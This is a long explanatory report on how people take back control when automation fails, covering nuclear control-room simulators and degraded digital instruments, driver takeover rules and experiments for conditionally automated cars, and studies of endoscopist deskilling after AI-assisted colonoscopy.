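An industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, specifies what a full-scope simulator must do. The American Nuclear Society first issued it in 1979 and revised it five times between 1985 and 2018. According to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, a plant tests its simulator, resolves any differences from the real control room and then declares that the two match. Inspectors check the result. The NRC has endorsed the 2009 edition of the standard as one acceptable way to meet its rules, and a plant may propose a different way if it can justify it.

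Operators return to the simulator throughout the requalification programme described earlier. In a 1992 survey that Hall and colleagues cite, plants used their simulators for an average of 2,000 hours a year, or about 38 hours a week.

A licensing examination tests a representative sample from a list of the knowledge and abilities that the job requires. In a crew scenario, a senior operator chooses the procedure that fits the plant's condition and reads out the steps, while the other operators check the instruments and work the controls. A scenario based on Three Mile Island might start with a relief valve that sticks open at full pressure. Examiners could then grade the crew on whether it recognises the leak, chooses the right procedure, keeps the core cool and shares information well.

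### How digital faults mislead operators

Operators learn to "trust their instrumentation", but digital instruments can fail in ways that are hard to see. O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010) reviewed experiments and plant events for the NRC in *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces*. They found that faults were common in plants with digital controls and could shut down a reactor or make equipment behave unexpectedly. The NRC published an updated version, *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, in December 2025. It mainly documents the research behind design guidelines issued in 2020, so most of its evidence is older than the publication date suggests.

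One of its examples is a tank with a pipe in and a pipe out, and a display that shows the water level and both flows. If only the level and the outflow have sensors, the computer has to calculate the inflow from how fast the level changes. When the level sensor drifts upwards, the display shows a rising level and a higher inflow that seems to explain it, so the operator has no reason to suspect the sensor. With a third sensor on the inlet pipe, the operator would see the level rise while the two flows stayed equal, which cannot happen in a working system.

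Reising and Sanderson tested this effect on 44 students who ran a simulated pasteurising plant. The students had either a conventional display or a graphic one that showed how the readings were related, with either a full or a minimal set of sensors. Only the group with the graphic display and the full set of sensors diagnosed more than half of the faults correctly. The group with the graphic display and the minimal set did worst. An AI model that both extracted the figures from a claim and wrote the summary could mislead an office reviewer in a similar way, because the summary would agree with any figure the model had misread.

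Faults at real plants have been just as hard to notice. At one plant, the system behind the main alarm panel locked up, and the crew worked without those alarms for more than an hour. An operator found the problem when a backup printer recorded an alarm that had not lit up on the panel. At the Perry plant in 2007, a status light indicated that a power supply was normal, although it could no longer carry the full load. When a second supply failed, the plant lost its main feedwater pumps and the reactor shut down.

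Delays can also mislead operators. An operator who raises a pump's speed and sees no change may raise it again, then find that both commands have taken effect. At a chemical plant, an overloaded computer stopped updating the control room's screens. Operators waiting for a response moved valves as far as they would go, which eventually led to an emergency shutdown.

#### Taking over from the automation

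When automation fails, a crew may have to reorganise its work as well as take the controls. Roth and O'Hara watched crews train with software that retrieved plant data and kept track of their place in the emergency procedures. With it, one or two people could carry out procedures that had previously needed three. When the software failed early in a simulated emergency, the crews successfully went back to paper and to working in threes. But they had only recently started to use the software, and NRC warns that the change could be much harder for a crew that normally worked with the computer. This fits Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators.

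O'Hara and colleagues also analysed 22 possible faults in a controller that regulates the water supply to a steam generator. For each fault, they worked out what the controller would do and what the operators would see.

| Effect on automatic control | Faults | What operators would see |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 9 | A message or a wrong reading |
| Continues | 8 | Nothing |
| Stops, so the crew must take over | 5 | Information on a screen, but no alarm |

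The eight hidden faults would do no immediate harm, but could make a later failure worse. Another fault would make the display show too low a water level while the controller kept working correctly. An operator who trusted the display might add water and cause a shutdown, though other instruments would probably reveal the mistake. This was an analysis on paper, so it identifies faults that a crew could miss but does not measure how often crews would miss them.

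### Crews with false or missing readings

At the Halden Project, a research centre in Norway, two professional crews each worked through five simulated accidents, including a burst tube in a steam generator. The instruments worked properly in one scenario, but readings were missing or incorrect in the other four. NRC reports that the crews detected the instrument problems in most of those scenarios but not all. They missed them when they were concentrating on another part of the accident or on the details of a procedure.

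Crews typically detected a false reading after someone pointed it out to the whole crew and they compared it with other instruments. In some cases they had noticed that a reading did not change as it should after an action such as opening a valve. The faults usually caused confusion at first and made the accident take longer to manage. They also led crews to use incorrect procedures. Operators reported trusting the displays less when readings were wrong than when they were missing.

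In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) ran a pilot study with one crew of two. They simulated a cyberattack that made readings look normal during two kinds of coolant leak, one of them based on Three Mile Island. The crew faced each leak once with true readings and twice with false ones. The core had enough cooling every time, and the operators' ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false readings.

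This is weak evidence that the false readings did no harm. Automatic safety systems did part of the work, and the crew always saw the true readings first, while still learning where to find the panels. The operators also spent the first day trying to diagnose each problem, then switched to just following the procedures. They said this was more realistic because operators at a plant stabilize the reactor before diagnosing the problem.

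Good procedures can therefore let a crew act safely before anyone knows what has failed. An office could prepare a similar procedure, such as holding all large payments whenever staff suspect the model is failing. But people rely on readings to choose which procedure to follow. Hall and colleagues describe a later study of attackers who know a plant's procedures and falsify readings to trick operators into taking harmful actions.

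The two tests of false readings involved only three crews in total. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) describes a larger Halden experiment with 14 crews of three licensed operators. The crews faced simpler and harder versions of two accidents, a burst steam-generator tube and a total loss of feedwater. One aim was to study masking, in which one problem hides the signs of another. Specialists in human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how likely people are to make errors, predicted how the crews would perform, and their predictions varied. Taylor (2014) writes in *Improving Scenario Analysis for HRA* that analysts can struggle to understand how a scenario will unfold and where crews will have problems.

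### What designers and trainers can do

NRC recommends that designers study how each fault would appear to the operator as well as how it would affect the equipment. Displays should flag suspect data and distinguish measured values from calculated ones. In the tank example, a label would show the operator that the inflow value depended on the level sensor. The analysis of the feedwater controller also led to a recommendation for an alarm when automatic control stops.

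Training should include examples of failing automation, so that operators know how the system can degrade and how their roles will change. In one study that NRC cites, training in manual operation significantly improved people's recovery from a loss of automation. Much of the other research used students and very simple systems, and NRC wants researchers to repeat it with professional operators in realistic control rooms.

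### The limits of a simulator test

Bainbridge's point that simulators cannot cover unforeseen faults applies to reactor crews too. In 2007 a failed diode at the North Anna plant in Virginia set off an emergency cooling system, and operators could not fully reset it from the control room. They had no procedure for this, so they had to rely partly on their own knowledge, and colleagues went into the plant to move valves by hand. A crew could pass every scenario in its training programme without practising that kind of improvisation.

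Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong. Adams and colleagues mixed unrelated faults into their tests so that the two operators would not learn the pattern, but they still suspected that some readings were false and joked about a cyberattack. Operators would probably be less suspicious on a quiet night shift after months without a fault.

Serious accidents are so rare that researchers have little to compare simulator results with. Even in a simulator, researchers need many runs to measure the rate of an uncommon error. If all 14 crews in an experiment handled a scenario correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

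The best reason to train in simulators despite these objections is that crews have nowhere else to practise safely. No plant would open a relief valve at full pressure to test whether its operators noticed, and operators who first see a false reading during a real accident may not get another chance to respond correctly.

### A simulator for work with a learned model

An office could build a simulator from a copy of its usual software and a set of past cases with known correct answers. It could run the real AI model on those cases and record the output, so it would not need to simulate the model the way a reactor simulator simulates a reactor. Trainers could then plant faults, such as an outage that leaves work half finished, very slow responses, or a fall in quality while the status page still shows normal operation.

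Realistic silent errors would be the hardest part to build. NRC criticises experiments that added equal noise to every sensor, since real faults usually affect only one or a few. An office would repeat that mistake if it scattered random wrong numbers through its cases, because staff might learn to spot only clumsy errors. It could instead use mistakes the model has made, or the output of an older or deliberately weakened model. Records of past mistakes include only those that somebody caught, so experts should also redo a random sample of cases from scratch to find errors everyone missed.

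Suppose an insurer's model normally gets 1% of claims wrong, and staff review every claim but catch only half of the errors, so they find one error in every 200 claims. During an exercise, trainers secretly substitute a version that overlooks an exclusion and gets 10% of claims wrong. If staff still catch half of the errors, they will now find one in every 20 claims. Trainers can record how many claims the team reviews before stopping the model, how many earlier errors the team finds when it rechecks those claims, and how well it handles the remaining claims by hand. Some sessions should contain no planted fault, so that staff do not always expect one and trainers can count false alarms.

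The office would also need its own version of the ANSI/ANS-3.5 tests to check that the simulator still matches the system that staff use. This could be difficult with a hosted model that changes without notice, because trainers would have to record new output and collect new errors after each significant change.

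## Experiments on drivers taking back control

A driver who takes over from a self-driving car is usually alone, may have been watching a film, and may have only seconds to react, whereas a reactor crew that takes over from failed automation has procedures, colleagues and years of simulator training.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2 the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must supervise it throughout. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the car does all the driving under certain conditions. The driver, now called the fallback-ready user, may look away but must respond to a takeover request. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over while it stays within the conditions it was built for. UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, also separate Level 2 from Level 3, since only Levels 3 to 5 may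 let the driver disengage.

### What happens after a takeover request

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways without the driver's input. The original rules limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

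If the need for the driver is known in advance, for example at a motorway exit, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For events not known in advance, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck, it must issue the request as soon as it detects them. It must also issue a request immediately after any failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

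| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both; suspend films and other distractions on its built-in screens; keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning, which must now include a vibration or other physical signal if the car is moving |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
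| During the manoeuvre | Turn on the hazard lights and brake to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |

The manoeuvre brings the car to a minimal risk condition. The car should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes by itself. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. Manufacturers may offer speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. The driver can still take over before the car stops.

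At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at a steady 4 m/s² would then take another nine seconds and 163 metres. At 60 km/h, the car would cover 167 metres in the ten seconds and 35 metres while braking.

These ten seconds are not guaranteed. After a severe failure, such as the loss of its power supply, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. It must still aim to let the driver take over safely, even if it can no longer meet the regulation's other requirements.

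#### Checking that somebody is available

The car must also monitor whether the driver can respond. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It treats the driver as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the driver does not react suitably, it must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

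Suppose a driver falls asleep and immediately stops showing any sign of being awake. A car that used all the time allowed would class the driver as unavailable after 30 seconds, issue a takeover request after 45 and begin to stop after 55 at the earliest. At 130 km/h, it would have travelled about 2 km by then. The delay does no harm if the car can handle that stretch of road alone. But if something it cannot handle appears after 20 seconds, it will issue the request to a sleeping driver who is still classed as available.

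### How much time drivers need

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested how early a car needs to ask the driver to take over. They gave inattentive drivers in a moving-base simulator one of two time budgets, the time between the request and the point at which the automation can no longer handle the situation. They compared both groups with people who had been driving manually. Drivers with the shorter budget decided and reacted faster, but generally less well.

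A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. A driver with little time may brake hard without checking the mirror, but with more time may look around first and change lanes. How quickly and how well drivers take over depends on the situation as well as the driver, so a single average reaction time cannot serve as a safe warning time.

The largest comparison of takeover times is by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which pooled average times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. It used three methods, including comparisons between conditions within the same study. All three linked faster takeovers with the same circumstances:

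- The situation was more urgent.
- The driver was not holding a device or doing a visual task unrelated to driving.
- The driver had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.
- The request included a sound or vibration, rather than only a visual signal or no signal at all.

Age had no consistent effect. The comparisons within studies are stronger evidence than the comparisons between studies, which *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) describes as correlational.

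Drivers take over faster when a request is urgent, so it is hard to tell how fast they can take over from how fast they choose to. Someone who receives a non-urgent request two kilometres before an exit may finish reading a message first. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to resume control, depending on how engaged they were in another task. These drivers may have been just as able to take over quickly. The escalating warning in Regulation 157 may reduce such delays by making them feel less acceptable.

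#### The slowest drivers

Many experiments report average takeover times of about two to six seconds, well below the ten seconds in Regulation 157. But the same review found that takeover times have a long tail, so a system built around the average driver would exclude many people. Zhang and colleagues also found that the average and spread of takeover times were highly correlated. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to widen the differences between drivers too, and the slowest may fall much further behind.

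If a fleet issued 10,000 takeover requests a day and 99% of drivers responded within ten seconds, 100 cars a day would still begin stopping on a motorway. An experiment with 30 drivers would probably include nobody who took longer than ten seconds, or one person at most. Martens and Zhang warn that individual times could have been much longer than their pooled averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

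### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Most experiments measure takeover time up to the moment the driver touches a control or switches off the automation. By then the driver may have looked at the road only briefly. Gold and Bengler measured the steps of a takeover separately in 2014. When drivers had five seconds to take over, they first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5. When they had seven seconds, these times were 0.9 and 1.8 seconds.

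With two more seconds of warning, drivers therefore took only 0.3 seconds longer to touch the wheel. They then had 5.2 seconds left, compared with 3.5 after the shorter warning. They could use the extra 1.7 seconds to find the other cars, work out why the automation needed help and choose what to do. This plausibly explains why drivers in the 2013 experiment made better decisions with a longer warning, even though they reacted more slowly.

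Drivers may not have stable control as soon as they take over. After the automation has switched off, they may steer too sharply, brake for a hazard that is no longer there or wander within the lane. Measuring this requires recording the car's path and the driver's inputs for some time after the takeover. A test that measures only takeover time could therefore miss the out-of-the-loop problem. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* analysed only the time, not the quality of the takeover.

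Regulation 157 partly addresses the difference. During a takeover request, gripping the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or checking the mirrors. A driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Where someone looks is easier to measure than what they have understood, and a driver who counts as attentive may still have missed a motorcycle in the next lane.

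The regulation also prevents the car from switching automatically from Level 3 to a lower level of continuous assistance. A driver who mistakenly thought the car was still steering could let it drift. In 2010 Petermann and Schlag tested transitions between several levels of automation in a car whose passengers believed it was driving itself. Mode confusion, which also affected the Asiana crew, caused more problems in these transitions than in direct changes between high automation and manual driving.

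### Phones, drowsiness and repeated requests

Regulation 157 requires entertainment on the car's built-in displays to stop when a takeover request begins, but a film on a phone keeps playing. The regulation leaves rules for drivers' behaviour to individual countries. A phone may be the worse distraction because it occupies the driver's hands as well as their eyes, and Zhang and colleagues found slower takeovers with handheld devices. The driver must put the phone down before steering, and a stronger warning may not speed that up much.

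Drowsiness calls for a different remedy from distraction. A vibrating seat can make a distracted driver look up, but a driver who has just woken may need time before they can judge the traffic. Regulation 157 lets manufacturers use eye closure and blinking to check that a driver is available. These signs can show that the driver is awake, but they are weaker evidence that the driver is alert enough to take over well. A safer system might end automated driving while the driver is only sleepy and the road is easy, but the driver would then have to drive manually while tired.

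Participants get better at taking over with practice during an experiment. By the third or fourth takeover in a session, they know what the warning sounds like and expect another. An owner whose car almost never needs help may go months between requests. The first takeover in an experiment is therefore the best guide to how drivers would respond in a rare emergency, although Martens and Zhang note that participants still know they are in an experiment.

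Frequent requests to take over could keep owners practised, but they would also make the feature irritating. Routine handovers at motorway exits may partly substitute for these requests, because owners would use the same controls on most trips without waiting for a failure. But these handovers come with plenty of notice and in familiar places, so they would give little practice in diagnosing a sudden problem.

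### What short sessions can and cannot measure

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports a simulator experiment in which each participant took over nine times on a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit. The researchers varied the traffic and the activity that occupied the driver, and balanced the order of the scenarios between participants. Each session began with the car already driving itself, and the request to take over came only 30 to 60 seconds later.

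Participants therefore spent between 4.5 and 9 minutes in total waiting for the nine requests. Short waits make it efficient to compare traffic conditions or distractions, because each person can experience all of them. But they leave little time for boredom to develop, and Bainbridge expected attention to lapse only after half an hour. The requests also came only on straight roads, to reduce simulator sickness, so the experiment did not test how people take over on a bend.

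Studies on real roads avoid some of these problems. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, draws on laboratory work and an on-road study of non-critical takeovers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) analyses takeovers recorded during people's everyday trips. It cites research on German freeways and on where drivers look before and after a request to take over on public roads.

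Researchers can record takeovers on everyday trips, when drivers have real destinations and passengers and no experimenter is waiting for them to react. But researchers cannot ethically create a dangerous failure in traffic, so most of the takeovers they record will be mild. Drivers also choose when to use the automation. If they take over early on difficult roads, their takeovers may be smooth because they judged well when to step in, rather than because they can rescue the car late.

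#### Driving skill after years of automation

None of these designs measures skill decay, because participants arrive with their existing driving skills and do not lose them during an hour in a simulator. If they steer poorly after a takeover, the likely cause is the out-of-the-loop problem. A longer warning or a better display could help immediately, while more driving practice might do little.

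To measure skill decay, researchers would have to test the same people before and after several years of using automation, and compare them with people who kept driving manually. Participants should drive manually from the start of the test, so that slowness in regaining attention isn't mistaken for lost skill, and the test should measure how they respond to hazards as well as how they steer. Random assignment would be difficult because people choose their own cars, and those who buy automation may already drive less or dislike driving.

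Casner and colleagues found that pilots' ability to fly by hand held up better than their ability to navigate and diagnose problems. Similarly, drivers might still be able to steer after years of automation but be slower to predict that a car is about to cut in. This remains a hypothesis, because driving and flying need different skills.

Current limits on where and when cars can drive themselves may happen to preserve drivers' skill. If a car can drive itself only on motorways in good conditions, its owner still has to drive in towns, in rain and in the dark. Each extension of those limits would remove some of that practice. Unlike airline pilots, ordinary drivers generally need no recent practice to keep a licence, so a future owner could be legally qualified to take over after a year of almost no manual driving.

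### Why Mercedes-Benz paused its Level 3 system

Mercedes-Benz was the first company to offer a Level 3 system in the United States. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the company introduced the system, Drive Pilot, there in late 2023 on the EQS and S-Class sedans. Carscoops reported that it could drive at up to 95 km/h in Germany but only 60 km/h in the United States.

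Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, reports that owners could legally use Drive Pilot only in Germany and on limited stretches of highway in California and Nevada. It did not work in rain or at night.

In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot and left it out of the updated S-Class. The company's reasons were limited demand, high cost and technical constraints, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Since none of these reasons is that drivers took over badly, the pause is evidence about the market for a tightly restricted Level 3 system, but only weak evidence about whether people can take back control.

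According to WardsAuto, the company replaced Drive Pilot in the United States with what it calls a Level 2++ system. The new system can assist in more places, including cities, but the driver must supervise it. Customers therefore went from being ready to take over when asked to watching constantly, which Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to do.

WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz is still developing Level 3, with a later version planned for speeds up to 81 mph (about 130 km/h), the maximum under Regulation 157. It is also working on Level 4 cars, which need no driver. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) describes a robotaxi service that Mercedes-Benz is deploying in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese firm Momenta. According to Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplies the technology, plans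 to offer rides in S-Class robotaxis through Uber.

Robotaxi companies such as Waymo already no longer rely on a driver to take over, though remote staff may still guide the car. These companies can also choose their routes, maintain the whole fleet and send somebody to a stopped car. Private owners expect to drive almost anywhere, so it is harder to stop relying on the driver in private cars.

### New UN rules with and without a fallback user

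In June 2026, a UN forum approved its first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). One of them, draft Regulation No. 185, was not yet binding when the United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, and take effect that day, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and other parties object.

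The new framework covers cars that need a fallback user and cars that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a vehicle security company, explains that a car needing a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* proposed clarifying that both types must aim to stop in a safe location when they leave the conditions they were designed for, even if someone is behind the wheel.

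According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the framework relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the car is safe, and monitoring after sale. Monitoring could capture rare slow responses that an experiment with a few dozen drivers would miss, but only if manufacturers record failed takeovers in enough detail and regulators examine the records.

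In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework. It wants the fallback user's role to be transparent and warns against underestimating the demands on people who supervise automation.

### Is a person on call unsafe by design?

The case against Level 3 is that it encourages drivers to stop following the road, then depends on them when the automation has trouble. A longer warning gives them time to catch up, but only if the car detects that it needs help. If it misreads a lane marking without detecting the mistake, it will not issue a request. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road as required might notice the mistake, but a Level 3 driver may miss it because they are allowed to read.

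Supporters can reply that Regulation 157 requires the car to keep driving during the takeover request, brake or steer to avoid an imminent collision, and stop if nobody responds, so safety does not rest on the driver's reflexes. Ten seconds is also longer than the five to seven seconds in many experiments, although some severe failures will leave less time. At low speeds a car can stop in a short distance, and on separated roads it will not meet oncoming traffic or, normally, pedestrians.

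Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how safely the car can stop by itself. If it can nearly always reach the hard shoulder, a driver who is slow to take over causes a delay and perhaps a traffic jam, but such a car is close to Level 4 and needs the driver mainly to finish the journey. If the car often has to stop in a live lane, its occupants could be hit from behind, so the driver's response is still a safety measure. A manufacturer that claims its fallback user makes the car safe should be able to show how often users fail to respond and what happens when they do.

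The experiments give more support for relying on drivers to take over in a slow, tightly limited system than in general. They show that people usually respond within seconds and decide better with more time, but they do not establish how long a warning must be to work for everyone. Drive Pilot's tight limits also made it less useful to buyers. Raising the speed from 60 to 130 km/h would make a Level 3 system practical on ordinary motorway journeys, but the car would need nearly five times the distance to brake to a stop if the driver did not respond.

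## Field studies of professionals after routine AI use

Takeover experiments with drivers are too short for anyone to lose a skill. Field studies can follow people through months or years of ordinary work with automation and then examine how they manage without it. Most of the clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

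### The Polish colonoscopy study

At the end of 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland began using an AI model that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The trial they were in switched the tool on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before the tool arrived with unaided ones from the three months after (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

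The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Before the AI tool arrived, the rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 patients). Afterwards, when the doctors worked without it, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

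Different patients came in each period, so the researchers also calculated an adjusted odds ratio. In the first period, 226 patients had a detected adenoma and 569 did not, which gives odds of 0.397. In the second, the odds were 145 to 503, or 0.288, so the unadjusted odds ratio was 0.73. Adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between doctors, lowered the ratio to 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. This is a 31% drop in the odds of detection, not in the share of patients with a detected adenoma, which fell by about a fifth before adjustment.

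The doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to show that detection of the most dangerous growths did not decline.

The fall was also uneven. Rates dropped at all four centres, but most at the two that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance, so about two-thirds of the missing detections came from five people.

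### Changes in patients and workload

Patients in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), and more of them were men. Men have more adenomas and younger people have fewer, so these changes would have opposite effects on how many adenomas doctors find. Age alone is unlikely to explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to account for it.

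Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that it is unclear whether the trial's random schedule covered all the unaided patients in the second period. The study also has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out (withdrawal time), and even a skilled doctor will miss growths by hurrying.

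Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the data rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier schedule could have left doctors tired or short of time. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. Some of the extra ones probably filled slots previously used for screening, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The suspension could still have lowered the detection rate if patients from the waiting list were less likely to have adenomas.

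Results from the days when doctors used the tool are another reason to suspect a change in patients or pace. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such tools raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the only problem had been weaker unaided performance, detection with the tool should have been at least as good as before. The shortfall may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after adjustment. It could also be that doctors searched less carefully on all days and the tool only partly made up for it.

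Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because exposure to it may have weakened the skills of the doctors who worked without it in the comparison groups. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each comparison group had used AI before.

### Lost skill or less attention

Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors' caseloads support his view. The analysis includes 734 colonoscopies with the tool, an average of 39 per doctor, and the same doctors did 34 each without it in the same period. Participants in most skill-decay experiments stop practicing entirely, but these doctors had only reduced their practice without the tool.

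Changed habits are a more plausible cause. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths, and another in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. Neither experiment matches the Polish situation exactly, because the Polish doctors could see when the tool was off and had no reason to expect help then. They must have carried the habit over from days when it was on.

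In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust a tool to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding how to manage the growths they find. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The study did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else, so reallocation is possible but has no direct support.

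Three of the Polish researchers answered van de Sande and colleagues and other critics in the same issue. They described their work as hypothesis-generating and said trials must determine whether the effect is genuine. This is more cautious than the discussion in the original article, which says that exposure to AI "reduced" the detection rate. Yuichi Mori, one of the three, told Scientific American that deskilling had no established solution.

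A hospital planning for the loss of its AI needs to know why clinicians miss adenomas to choose the right remedy.

### Later studies of endoscopists

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp, a growth of any kind, that was at least 5 mm across. The table shows its results beside the Polish ones. The two countries' rates are not directly comparable because the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

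| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they first used it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the two unaided phases was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's central estimate, but not a drop in detection from 28% to about 23%.

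The experienced Norwegian doctors had also used AI more than the Polish doctors, in about 180 colonoscopies each. If using AI were enough to reduce skill, they should have lost more of it.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The harm might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit the attention explanation better than skill decay. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a brief decline, because it averaged each doctor's results over the whole final phase. A poor first week, when a hospital most needs its fallback, would barely affect that average.

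The trial has other limitations. The inexperienced doctors' final phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. A decline limited to polyps smaller than 5 mm would not appear.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues tested a longer period of mixed use. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in their unaided colonoscopies, while those with low rates showed no significant change. The study had no group that never used AI, so the doctors who improved over the three years may have done so for unrelated reasons.

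Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, accept that the Japanese result makes deskilling look less of a problem, but they raise a different concern. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. Henry and East suggest that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's team responds in *Reply to Henry and East* that the figures rest on 31 and 16 cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors were unlikely to overlook them. The team attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between patients. The dispute shows a weakness of the adenoma detection rate as a test of skill, since a doctor could keep a steady rate while becoming worse at finding the growths that matter most.

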